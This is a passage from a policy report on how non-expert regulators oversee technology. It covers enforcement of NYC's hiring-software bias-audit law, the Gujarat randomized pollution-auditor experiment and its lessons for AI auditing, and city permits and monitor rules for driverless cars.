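The published audits are probably also more favorable than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios in two categories and did not answer when they asked why.

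An employer can have good reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 can be used as evidence in a discrimination suit. The penalty for not publishing can in theory reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which is more than the $365,000 settlement in the federal government's first case over biased hiring software in 2023. But a penalty deters employers only if they expect to pay it. If the chance of the maximum fine is one in a thousand, the expected cost of hiding a bad audit is about $548 a year.

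This also makes it hard to judge the auditors. One firm marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The firm may pass every tool it audits, or it may be reasonably strict but have clients who don't publish the audits they fail.

### What the auditors said

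For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other people working with the law between July and December 2023. Most supported the law's aims but thought it pursued them badly. One saw it as a flawed but necessary first attempt: "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better."

The interviewed auditors disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some offered to prepare clients for the audit or help fix any bias it found, and two said this work paid better than the audits. Others thought an auditor should give a verdict and no advice. American law bars the auditors of public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services, but DCWP's rule does not mention advisory work. Some employers had used their own staff as auditors, reasoning that another department counted as independent, but DCWP's final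 rule forbids this. Two interviewees worried that the fee itself could compromise an auditor, a problem economists had already studied among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

Getting the data was the main practical difficulty. The vendor that built the tool often holds the records, and the law does not require it to give them to the auditor. Auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements and vendors who worried about exposing trade secrets. One interviewee described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data for an audit.

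Even with access, the auditor had wide freedom in choosing data. The same interviewee said of a client's records that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the firm would not. Other interviewees said some auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP prohibits. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country is. If it also assumed that half the selected candidates were women, the impact ratio would be 1 even if the tool favored one sex.

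The law had some good effects inside companies. Several interviewees said it got clients to write down what their systems did, often for the first time, and gave ordinary staff a reason to ask questions about them. Wright and colleagues also think this is where the law is most likely to help. The benefit is real but modest for a law that was supposed to let job seekers protect themselves. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages per search and often found nothing.

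### The state audits the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the fullest account. Both work for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the silent duplicates, and DCI would gain business from stricter enforcement. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports the same main findings.

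DCWP relied almost entirely on complaints, so the state's auditors tested whether a complaint could reach it. They called 311, the city's general information line, posing as people with a problem under Local Law 144. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so those calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. The city's website also had no clear instructions for making this kind of complaint.

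A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports 12 test calls and two real complaints. The sample of test calls is small, but it is enough to show a serious problem. If operators misrouted only half of such calls, nine or more failures out of 12 would happen about 7% of the time.

Before a complaint could be misrouted, an applicant had to realize that a tool was unaudited and call the city. In a hypothetical case with fairly generous numbers, 1,000 applicants encounter an unaudited tool, one in ten realize it, and one in 20 of those phone the city. That makes five calls, of which DCWP would receive one or two. Two complaints in two years are therefore what one would expect whether hardly any employers were breaking the law or a great many were.

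The state's auditors then repeated one of DCWP's own reviews. DCWP had reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and identified one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has investigated most of these potential violations, but the gap between the two reviews is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

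DCWP took the 32 companies it checked from lists that the Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled. Every company on those lists had already published an audit, so the agency checked none of the employers that had not.

DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), which had advised it on the rule and could have advised it on the audits. DCWP did not track when each company's yearly audit was due or follow up leads from federal discrimination cases.

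The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better training, proper records of complaints, consultations with OTI, checks on the yearly deadline, and demonstrations of the tools where useful.

The agency declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the problems the state had found, though it said it might review some of them. These steps would have produced evidence about how common violations are. Without them, the agency will continue to see no evidence of widespread non-compliance, even if many employers are breaking the law.

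### Expertise was only part of the problem

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the mayor in office when the law passed had given DCWP no new resources to carry it out. Both points are fair, but neither explains most of what went wrong.

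| Failure | Main cause | Would an in-house expert have prevented it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints went to the wrong office | Poor management | No |
| Nobody checked employers without a posted audit | Priorities and money | No |
| Companies posted audits based on random or unsuitable data | Expertise | Probably |
| Audits had missing dates or impossible ratios | Lack of routine checks | Yes, but so would a careful clerk |
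| Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them | Legal design | No |
| Employers may keep using a tool with bad results | Legal design | No |

Expertise matters most for judging data, because it takes statistical training to tell whether an auditor has pooled incompatible jobs or chosen a convenient year. Some of the state's 17 findings probably involved such problems. But the Comptroller's office isn't a specialist AI regulator either, and it found them by reading the same documents more carefully than the city had.

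A lack of money excuses some of DCWP's failures better than others. The Cornell students made about 620 searches of up to half an hour each, which is at most 310 hours, or roughly two months' work for one employee. DCWP could have afforded that. Pursuing an employer that insists it is exempt costs much more, because an investigator has to establish how recruiters actually use the score.

DCWP could probably have asked a large employer which hiring software it used and how, even if a researcher or a job applicant could not. The state's auditors concluded that DCWP could look for violations without waiting for a complaint, and the agency, in its reply, cited a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Wright and colleagues, however, write that the law gives DCWP no power to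 investigate proactively.

The remaining explanation is the agency's priorities. Mayuga told the Council that hiring software "was and remains an issue area outside the scope of the agency", three and a half years after the Council had assigned it to the agency. She described the agency's approach as "education-first". There is a reasonable case for this, because DCWP enforces many laws whose victims know they have lost money and complain, and a manager with too few investigators will naturally send them to those cases first. But rejected applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about.

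Better staff and a more determined commissioner could not have fixed the problems in the law itself. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any tool that reduces an applicant to a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. An inspector could then tell whether the law covers a tool by looking at the software. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool, so that a missing audit would show up as a gap in the agency's list. Both proposals replace a judgment about how people make decisions with a fact that a clerk can check, and they would help an agency without experts more than one with them.

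### A stronger agency in 2026

DCWP now has more of the money and determination it lacked. Samuel Levine, who previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau, took over as commissioner in early 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased the agency's budget, staff and technical capacity in his first ten months, according to WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies facing such agencies.

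The most relevant change is a new Research and Analytics Division, which hires expertise in-house, as Brooks-Powers urged DCWP to do at the January 2023 hearing. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the city's data research division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. Its leader, Sam Krinsky, said it would use analytics to strengthen the city's enforcement of wage and hour laws.

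The DoorDash case shows that a city consumer agency can make good use of analysts, but bias in hiring software is harder to investigate. Unpaid wages are a sum of money, and the workers know who owes it to them. An analyst looking for biased hiring would need data on rejected applicants, including their race and sex, which many employers never collected. DCWP would also have to decide which employers to ask.

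Levine wants to regulate AI largely through existing city laws. He set out this strategy in a speech at the end of September, and the Council held its first citywide hearing on AI on October 5, with testimony from technology companies, worker advocates and former employees of AI developers (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). One former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI told council members that human extinction was a possible outcome.

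DCWP's own plans are closer to its traditional work. WilmerHale lists personalized pricing, hidden fees, subscriptions and customer-service chatbots among the agency's targets. The firm also advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools, so it evidently thinks the agency might enforce Local Law 144. It is unclear whether DCWP has fined anyone under that law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025, and the state's auditors described such actions as rare.

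The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not appear to be planning a better bias audit. Its *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* lists the rules it expects to write between July 2026 and June 2027. For the chapter that contains the hiring-software rules, the agenda lists changes on hidden fees, subscriptions, funeral prices and tax preparers, but none on bias audits. The agenda is not binding, and DCWP could still add a rule during the year, as it did in 2022 with the first fines for automated employment decision tools.

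In the same agenda, DCWP plans to make food-delivery companies keep records that show whether they are obeying the city's fee caps. A similar rule for hiring software could give the new analysts records to examine by requiring employers to document which tools they use, how much weight they give the scores, and why they think a tool is exempt.

They would probably still need outside help with the software itself. DCWP has promised to consult OTI, but the city's oversight of its own AI has had similar weaknesses. City & State (2026) reported that the state Comptroller had criticized the city for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools and for doing some risk assessments only on a "consultative or voluntary basis". OTI said it was reviewing the recommendations.

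## Who pays the auditor: the pollution experiment in Gujarat

Some of New York's bias auditors worried that taking a fee from the company under audit could compromise the result. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the way about half of a group of factories got their pollution auditors, then had other people measure the pollution again.

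The researchers worked with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board employs engineers and scientists, so it isn't fully a lay body. But it was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not inspect them all, so it depended on outside auditors.

### How the old scheme worked

The scheme began with a lawsuit. In 1995, farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which funds evaluations of public programs, including this one. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year.

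Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's smoke and wastewater, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The rules looked strict. Every team needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false readings.

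A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants paid 24,000 on average and could reportedly buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The board distrusted the readings, thought them useless for enforcement, and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't following up on them.

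### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a small profit.
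3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's and divided by the pollutant's standard deviation. If an auditor reported 140 units, the college found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, the score was −1. They then averaged the scores across pollutants. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch is weak evidence of misreporting, but averaging tends to cancel out random differences without hiding a habit of reporting low. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate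 quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed at 45,000.

This design needs very little expertise from the regulator. Somebody has to know how to sample a chimney, but the official only has to compare two readings from the same chimney.

### False reports fell by about 80%

The legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% of the plants they re-measured were over the limit.

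The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit. They would have if plants had been cleaning up exactly as much as the law required, so compliance does not explain the cluster in the auditors' readings.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
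| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over re-measurements, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, though the 39% suggests that some auditors were still inventing numbers.

The difference came from the rules, not from more honest auditors choosing to join the new scheme. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new rules than under the old ones.

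Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

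This result is shakier than the one about auditors, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11. They argue the extreme readings are real because those plants had records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and the board's penalties probably explain why. When an inspection found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when pollution was above ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only when they expected the board to act on them.

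Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits.

### Which of the four changes did the work?

The experiment can't show the effect of each part of the new rules, because every plant under them got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part separately.

The researchers also doubt that the parts would work alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money if nobody checked the readings. Checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid the old market price could not afford to take the samples.

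The pollution that auditors reported had been falling under the new rules, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Also, under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately after the colleges had re-measured one of their plants. The researchers didn't randomize either comparison, but both suggest that checks and rewards had effects of their own.

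### What Gujarat kept

In 2012, the board's leadership approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checking. The board then needed the High Court's permission, so the changes didn't start until January 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official has any say.

As of 2019, Gujarat had not started the re-checks that would have shown whether the rest of the reform was still working. 3ie found that officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and sending nobody to the plants. The officials did not explain why, but 3ie suspected a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

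In 2022, India's national auditor reviewed 26 of the scheme's reports, all on large plants. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues* records mismatches between the air readings of the scheme's auditors and those from the board's own inspections and automatic monitors. It doesn't give how large they were, so it doesn't show whether false reporting has come back. The board was also less able to check than before. Its permits under the main pollution laws had more than tripled in 12 years, while the number of samples it analyzed rose by only a quarter, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of its posts.

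Other states were slow to copy the reform. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered it but kept self-certification. In August 2025, the national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment and let government-assigned auditors enter plants and take samples. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits that a plant commissions itself, so it is unclear which audits must be randomly assigned.

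### Evidence from other fields

South Korea has tried something similar with financial audits, but the results were less encouraging. Its financial regulator used to choose the auditors for companies it thought likely to pressure them. In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) compared these companies with others, and with themselves in years when they chose their own auditors, and found no consistent improvement. The regulator's auditors worked fewer hours, and the accounts contained larger adjustments that depended on managers' judgment, which researchers treat as a sign of weak auditing. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the paper.

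This is evidence against relying on assignment alone, but it doesn't contradict the Gujarat result. Most Korean assignments lasted only a year or two, so an auditor could still hope to keep the client afterwards, although results were similar for assignments of more than three years. The researchers also had to infer audit quality from indirect signs, because there is no second measurement of a company's true profits to check against. Companies usually got an assigned auditor when something was wrong, which may have made their accounts look worse in those years, though Bae and colleagues argue that choosing problem companies should, if anything, have made an improvement easier to find.

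Korea later extended the system so that companies choose their auditor for six years and the regulator chooses it for the next three. The evidence on this version is mixed. Kim and Kim associate it with better financial reporting. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, a study of listed companies from 2017 to 2022, found that audit quality fell on average but rose where the previous auditor had stayed for six years or more.

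Korean companies also pay whatever their assigned auditor demands. The average fee for a listed company more than doubled from its 2017 level, to 283 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. New minimum audit hours account for some of the rise. But auditors can also easily overcharge clients who can't switch to another firm, which is one reason the Gujarat experiment fixed the fee.

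Factory inspections show that other things besides payment influence what auditors find. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, which could partly be because better factories are more willing to pay. They also reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when the team was all male, and when someone on it had visited the factory before. A regulator that took over paying auditors would still have to worry about their competence and their familiarity with the factories.

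### How much of this applies to AI?

The Gujarat design relies on pollution being measurable, subject to a legal limit, and cheap to measure a second time.

Bias audits of hiring software have the first feature, since the impact ratio is a number. They could also have the third, because the pool of last year's applicants doesn't change between visits. But a second auditor would have to take the records directly from the hiring system instead of the employer's file, and New York's law doesn't give auditors the right to do that.

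New York City sets no minimum ratio that hiring software must meet in a bias audit. An employer with a bad result is therefore in roughly the same position as a Gujarat plant slightly over the pollution limit, which had little to fear from the regulator and did not clean up. Randomly assigning auditors and re-checking their work would probably make the published numbers more accurate, but might not make the software any fairer.

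Audits of advanced AI models, which Illinois has written into law, are further from the Gujarat case. Some of the work produces numbers, like how often a model helps with a dangerous request, and a second team could repeat such a test cheaply if the company gave it the same version of the model. But there is no agreed limit for these numbers, and much of what an auditor needs to know about an AI company isn't a test score.

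For example, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that auditors meet the people responsible for AI-assisted research and ask open questions to find out whether they understand the work. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but must base their verdict on their own understanding. A regulator could send a second panel of auditors, but by then the staff would have heard the questions. Two honest panels might also disagree, so the regulator would need to know how often that happens before treating a disagreement as a warning sign.

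Recent proposals for AI auditing focus heavily on conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that fees not depend on results, that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that staff wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) warns against auditors who also work as consultants. These rules are sensible, but an auditor that follows them all may still want the company to hire it again next year. Gujarat's old scheme also had safeguards, including compulsory rotation, and they failed while plants hired their own auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which compares audit systems across many fields, found rotation in only a minority of them.

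*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) would let companies choose their auditor only where people understand the risk well and the test is standardized. American law has a similar rule for medical devices. Makers of many simpler devices can send their applications to an accredited outside reviewer, but applications for permanent implants and devices in the highest risk class must go to the federal regulator (*The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*). By this standard, a company could perhaps choose who calculates its impact ratios, but not who decides whether an advanced model is safe.

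Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it, so a regulator would have to exclude them from the draw. The rest would need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year to complicated clients like these.

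## City permits for driverless cars in New York, Boston and Minneapolis

A city deciding about driverless cars can't check their safety quickly, as Gujarat's regulator could check an auditor's honesty by sending a second team to the same chimney. The crashes the city most wants to prevent are too rare to observe in a few days, or even a few months, so New York City collected a thick file from each company that wanted to test. Council members in Boston and Minneapolis tried to require a person in every car.

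All three cities were responding mainly to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company. Waymo was running driverless cars in 15 cities by October 2026, according to MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026).

### What a company must send New York City

In 2021, a company was already testing self-driving cars in New York City with only a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The city had no role in reviewing permit applications, and the state did not tell it when a company was about to start testing. The city's Department of Transportation (NYC DOT) therefore hurried to create its own permit, according to its *Notice of Adoption*. A company must get the state's approval before it applies to the city, and then pays the city $5,000 a year.

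The table below combines the rule with the application form, NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicle Demonstration or Testing Permit Program Application Checklist*.

| Subject | What the company supplies | Does anyone at the city test it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | A signed statement that the car and its operator together will drive more safely than a human driver, plus a history of earlier testing | No |
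| Cybersecurity | A signed statement that the car meets "appropriate and applicable industry standards" | No |
| Operator | Signed statements that a licensed and trained person will be in the driver's seat, plus a training plan and a list of names | No, but officials review the training program |
| Vehicle standards | A signed statement that the car meets federal and state standards or has an exemption | No |
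| Emergencies | Plans for working with police and first responders | No, but the company must discuss them with the police and fire departments |
| Insurance | Proof of at least $5 million in automobile cover | Officials can check the documents |
| Record | Every crash in the past three years and a report on traffic violations in the past 12 months | No, but an unsafe record is grounds for refusal |
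| Federal self-assessment | The company's own safety report to the federal car-safety agency | No |
| Driving | A test drive before testing starts | Yes, officials supervise it |

Five of these documents are self-certifications, and they require less than they seem to. The safety statement covers the car and the operator "collectively", so a company with mediocre software and an alert driver could sign it honestly. The cybersecurity statement doesn't specify a standard. NYC DOT revised it after the public hearing to resemble a California requirement.

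NYC DOT requires companies to follow the most recent versions of two Society of Automotive Engineers documents when training operators. The city's requirement therefore changes whenever the society revises either document, without a decision by anyone at the city.

The company also has some control over its own record. It must report how often its cars ran a red light, failed to yield to an ambulance or blocked a lane, but the form covers only cases in which the company "has determined" that the car or operator committed the violation. The company has less discretion over what counts as a crash, and it must attach the police report for serious ones.

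NYC DOT may refuse a permit if a certification is missing. The rule does not provide for checking whether a certification is true, and it gives officials no access to the driving software. Companies also do not have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, as described in the UL 4600 standard for autonomous vehicles.

### What officials can learn from a test drive

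The supervised drive is the only item that gives the city its own evidence. It can expose a car that is plainly not ready, but not much more. A car that made a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles, a terrible record, would still have about a 98% chance of completing a 20-mile drive without one.

Once testing starts, the company must report its mileage, its crashes, and each time the operator took control from the software. The number of takeovers is useful but hard to interpret. A low number may mean that the software is good or that the operator isn't paying attention, and a company that tells its operators to be cautious will look worse than one that doesn't.

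The permit makes better use of what the city already knows, because NYC DOT's staff need to understand streets rather than machine learning to administer it. NYC DOT decides where and when the cars may drive, and can keep them out of areas where the traffic is too difficult. The company must report any crash within four hours (the draft rule allowed two), and NYC DOT can suspend a permit immediately for a safety violation.

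### How Waymo's permit ended

New York Mayor Eric Adams opened applications for permits to test autonomous vehicles in March 2024. The city also promised to meet regularly with companies before and during testing (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases Requirements, Opens Permit Applications for Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2024). Waymo received the first permit in August 2025. It covered up to eight cars in Manhattan and Downtown Brooklyn until late September, with a trained specialist behind the wheel at all times (CBS News, *Self-driving cars coming to NYC as Waymo is given green light*). The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission prohibited the cars from working as taxis, according to The Washington Times (2025).

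According to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, the city later extended the permit to March 31, 2026, without increasing the number of cars. The permit then expired, along with Waymo's state permit. THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026) says that Waymo had reported no collisions to NYC DOT during the tests. The company declined to share any other findings with the news site.

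A clean record over seven months is weak evidence about serious crashes when the fleet has only eight cars. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every five million miles (a round number for illustration), and the eight cars each drive 50 miles a day, or 400 miles in total. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of going 15 million miles without a serious crash, so the city would need about that many miles without one to be 95% confident that the cars were safer. At 400 miles a day, this would take 103 years. Minor collisions are more common, so their absence is more informative, but the people behind the wheel may have prevented some.

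Testing seems to have ended more because of state politics than because of anything the city learned from it. New York law requires drivers to keep one hand on the wheel. Companies can get an exemption for testing under a state pilot program, but they cannot run commercial robotaxis (WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget*, 2026). In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because, her spokesperson said, "the support was not there" (Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*).

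This left Waymo hoping that the state budget would at least renew its testing permit. Legislators passed the budget in late May, after its April 1 deadline, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Mamdani, State Workers Win Big in Budget* (2026). One of the budget bills included an extension of the state's autonomous-vehicle law (New York State Assembly's *A10008 Summary*). Even with a new state permit, Waymo would need a city permit, and Zohran Mamdani had replaced Adams as mayor. An NYC DOT spokesperson told THE CITY that public safety was the top priority for testing, but also that "any AV policy decisions will center workers and their well-being".

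### A person in every car

New York's rule required a person behind the wheel while a company tested its cars. Council members in Boston and Minneapolis wanted to require one after testing as well, once the cars were carrying passengers.

In 2025, two Boston councilors proposed an ordinance that would have banned commercial driverless cars until an advisory board had studied their effects. According to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos*, the board would have included city officials and representatives of four labor organizations, among them the Teamsters and the App Drivers Union. The board would then have advised the mayor on whether to allow the cars. Any permit would have had to require a human safety operator.

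No finding from the study could therefore have changed the operator requirement. A Waymo spokesperson said Boston would be banning autonomous vehicles "based entirely on vibes", according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. In October 2025, the chair of the committee reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work before a vote.

Minneapolis got further. Its ordinance would have required a license for each company and a human monitor in each driverless rideshare car. Monitors would have had to hold a driver's license and earn at least the minimum wage (MPR News, *Waymo robotaxi regulation up for Minneapolis City Council vote*, 2026). The council passed the ordinance on October 1 with seven of its 13 members in favor. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and explained his veto on television the next day (Longworth, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026).

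On October 15, the council tried to override the mayor's veto. It needed nine votes and again got seven, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Five members voted against the override, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Supporters said they would try again.

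A monitor is a proxy requirement, and a council has clear reasons to like it. Anybody on the sidewalk can tell whether someone is in the driver's seat. The state already tests and licenses drivers, so the city needs no new test. A monitor also fills a legal gap. Minnesota has no specific rules for driverless cars, and its traffic laws generally assume that a driver can take responsibility after a crash or when the police pull a car over (MPR News' *Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions as Waymo test-driving continues* (2026)). The rule can also give a council time to work out fuller ones. Council member Robin Wonsley, one of its main supporters, argued that the city needed "something in place" in the meantime.

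### What a monitor does for safety

A person in the car makes it safer only if they are paying attention and can take over. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Where the operator sits also matters, because only the driver's seat puts them at the steering wheel. According to Claims Journal, Texas let Tesla put its safety operators in the passenger seat in Austin, while California required them behind the wheel in San Francisco.

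Better software also makes the monitor's job harder. If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles and a monitor covers 100 miles per shift, the monitor will wait an average of 100 shifts, or about five months of full-time work, before having to intervene, and must then react within a second or two. New York tried to address this by requiring trained operators and making companies report shift lengths. The main conditions in Minneapolis, a driver's license and a minimum wage, would have done little to keep monitors alert.

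The monitor requirement also provides no evidence about the software, because a car with dangerous software would comply as well as one with excellent software. A council that wanted to know when it could safely remove the monitor would have to collect other data, such as takeovers per thousand miles, and find someone who could interpret it.

For early testing, these arguments support improving the rule rather than dropping it. Waymo itself puts people behind the wheel when it starts in a new city, and a trained operator is a sensible precaution while nobody knows how well the software will handle local streets. The case for requiring an operator is much weaker when a system has already driven millions of miles elsewhere with nobody in the car.

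### Jobs and safety

Supporters of the monitor wanted it for jobs as well as safety, and in Boston jobs were the main concern. Henry Santana, one of the ordinance's sponsors, said it would protect jobs from a "robotaxi takeover". Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposed the ordinance, reported that the advisory board would study traffic and employment. Claims Journal also describes a study of the effects on drivers' jobs.

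In Minneapolis, the sponsors gave both safety and economic reasons. Wonsley spoke of robotaxis' "economic and physical dangers". Her colleague Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Unions have combined the two arguments before. After California's governor vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have required human drivers in self-driving trucks, the head of the state's labor federation accused officials of "trading our safety and jobs" for corporate profits (Fortune (2023)).

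A city council has every right to care about jobs, and New York's taxi commission alone licenses close to 180,000 drivers. But when one rule requires a monitor for both safety and jobs, the two aims call for different decisions as the cars improve. If the monitor is there for safety, the council should drop the requirement once crash data shows the cars are safe enough without one. If the monitor is there to protect jobs, the requirement matters most at that point, because companies would otherwise do without drivers, and crash data has almost no bearing on whether to keep it.

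The rule would probably not have created many monitoring jobs either. A robotaxi company that must pay somebody to sit in each car has the costs of a taxi firm plus those of the sensors. Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance "a de facto ban", and Frey's office called it "a back door ban". Both wanted it to fail, but the economics support their description. The ordinance would have protected existing drivers mainly by keeping robotaxis out.

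### The evidence a council would have to weigh

Whether keeping robotaxis out makes the streets safer depends on how they compare with human drivers. Waymo told THE CITY that over 170 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas.

If the figure is roughly right, luck cannot explain it. If human drivers had one serious crash every five million miles, an illustrative rate, they would have had 34 over that distance, compared with about three for Waymo's cars. A count of three is statistically compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, so the real reduction would be between 74% and 98%. The advantage would disappear only if Waymo had overstated the human crash rate by a factor of about 12.

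On those numbers, a ban would lead to more injuries. If people drove the 10 million miles a year that robotaxis would otherwise have driven in a city, they would have about two serious crashes a year, compared with about one every six years for Waymo's cars.

Deaths are harder to compare. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about two in the distance Waymo reports. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be due to chance.

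Waymo calculated the 92% figure itself, and a council would want someone else to check it. The journalist Timothy Lee has also reported that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, according to Reason. But Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner who now directs transportation research at Hunter College's Roosevelt House, told THE CITY that the companies had funded or carried out all the studies they cite. He said "truly independent" studies should come before driverless cars reach New York.

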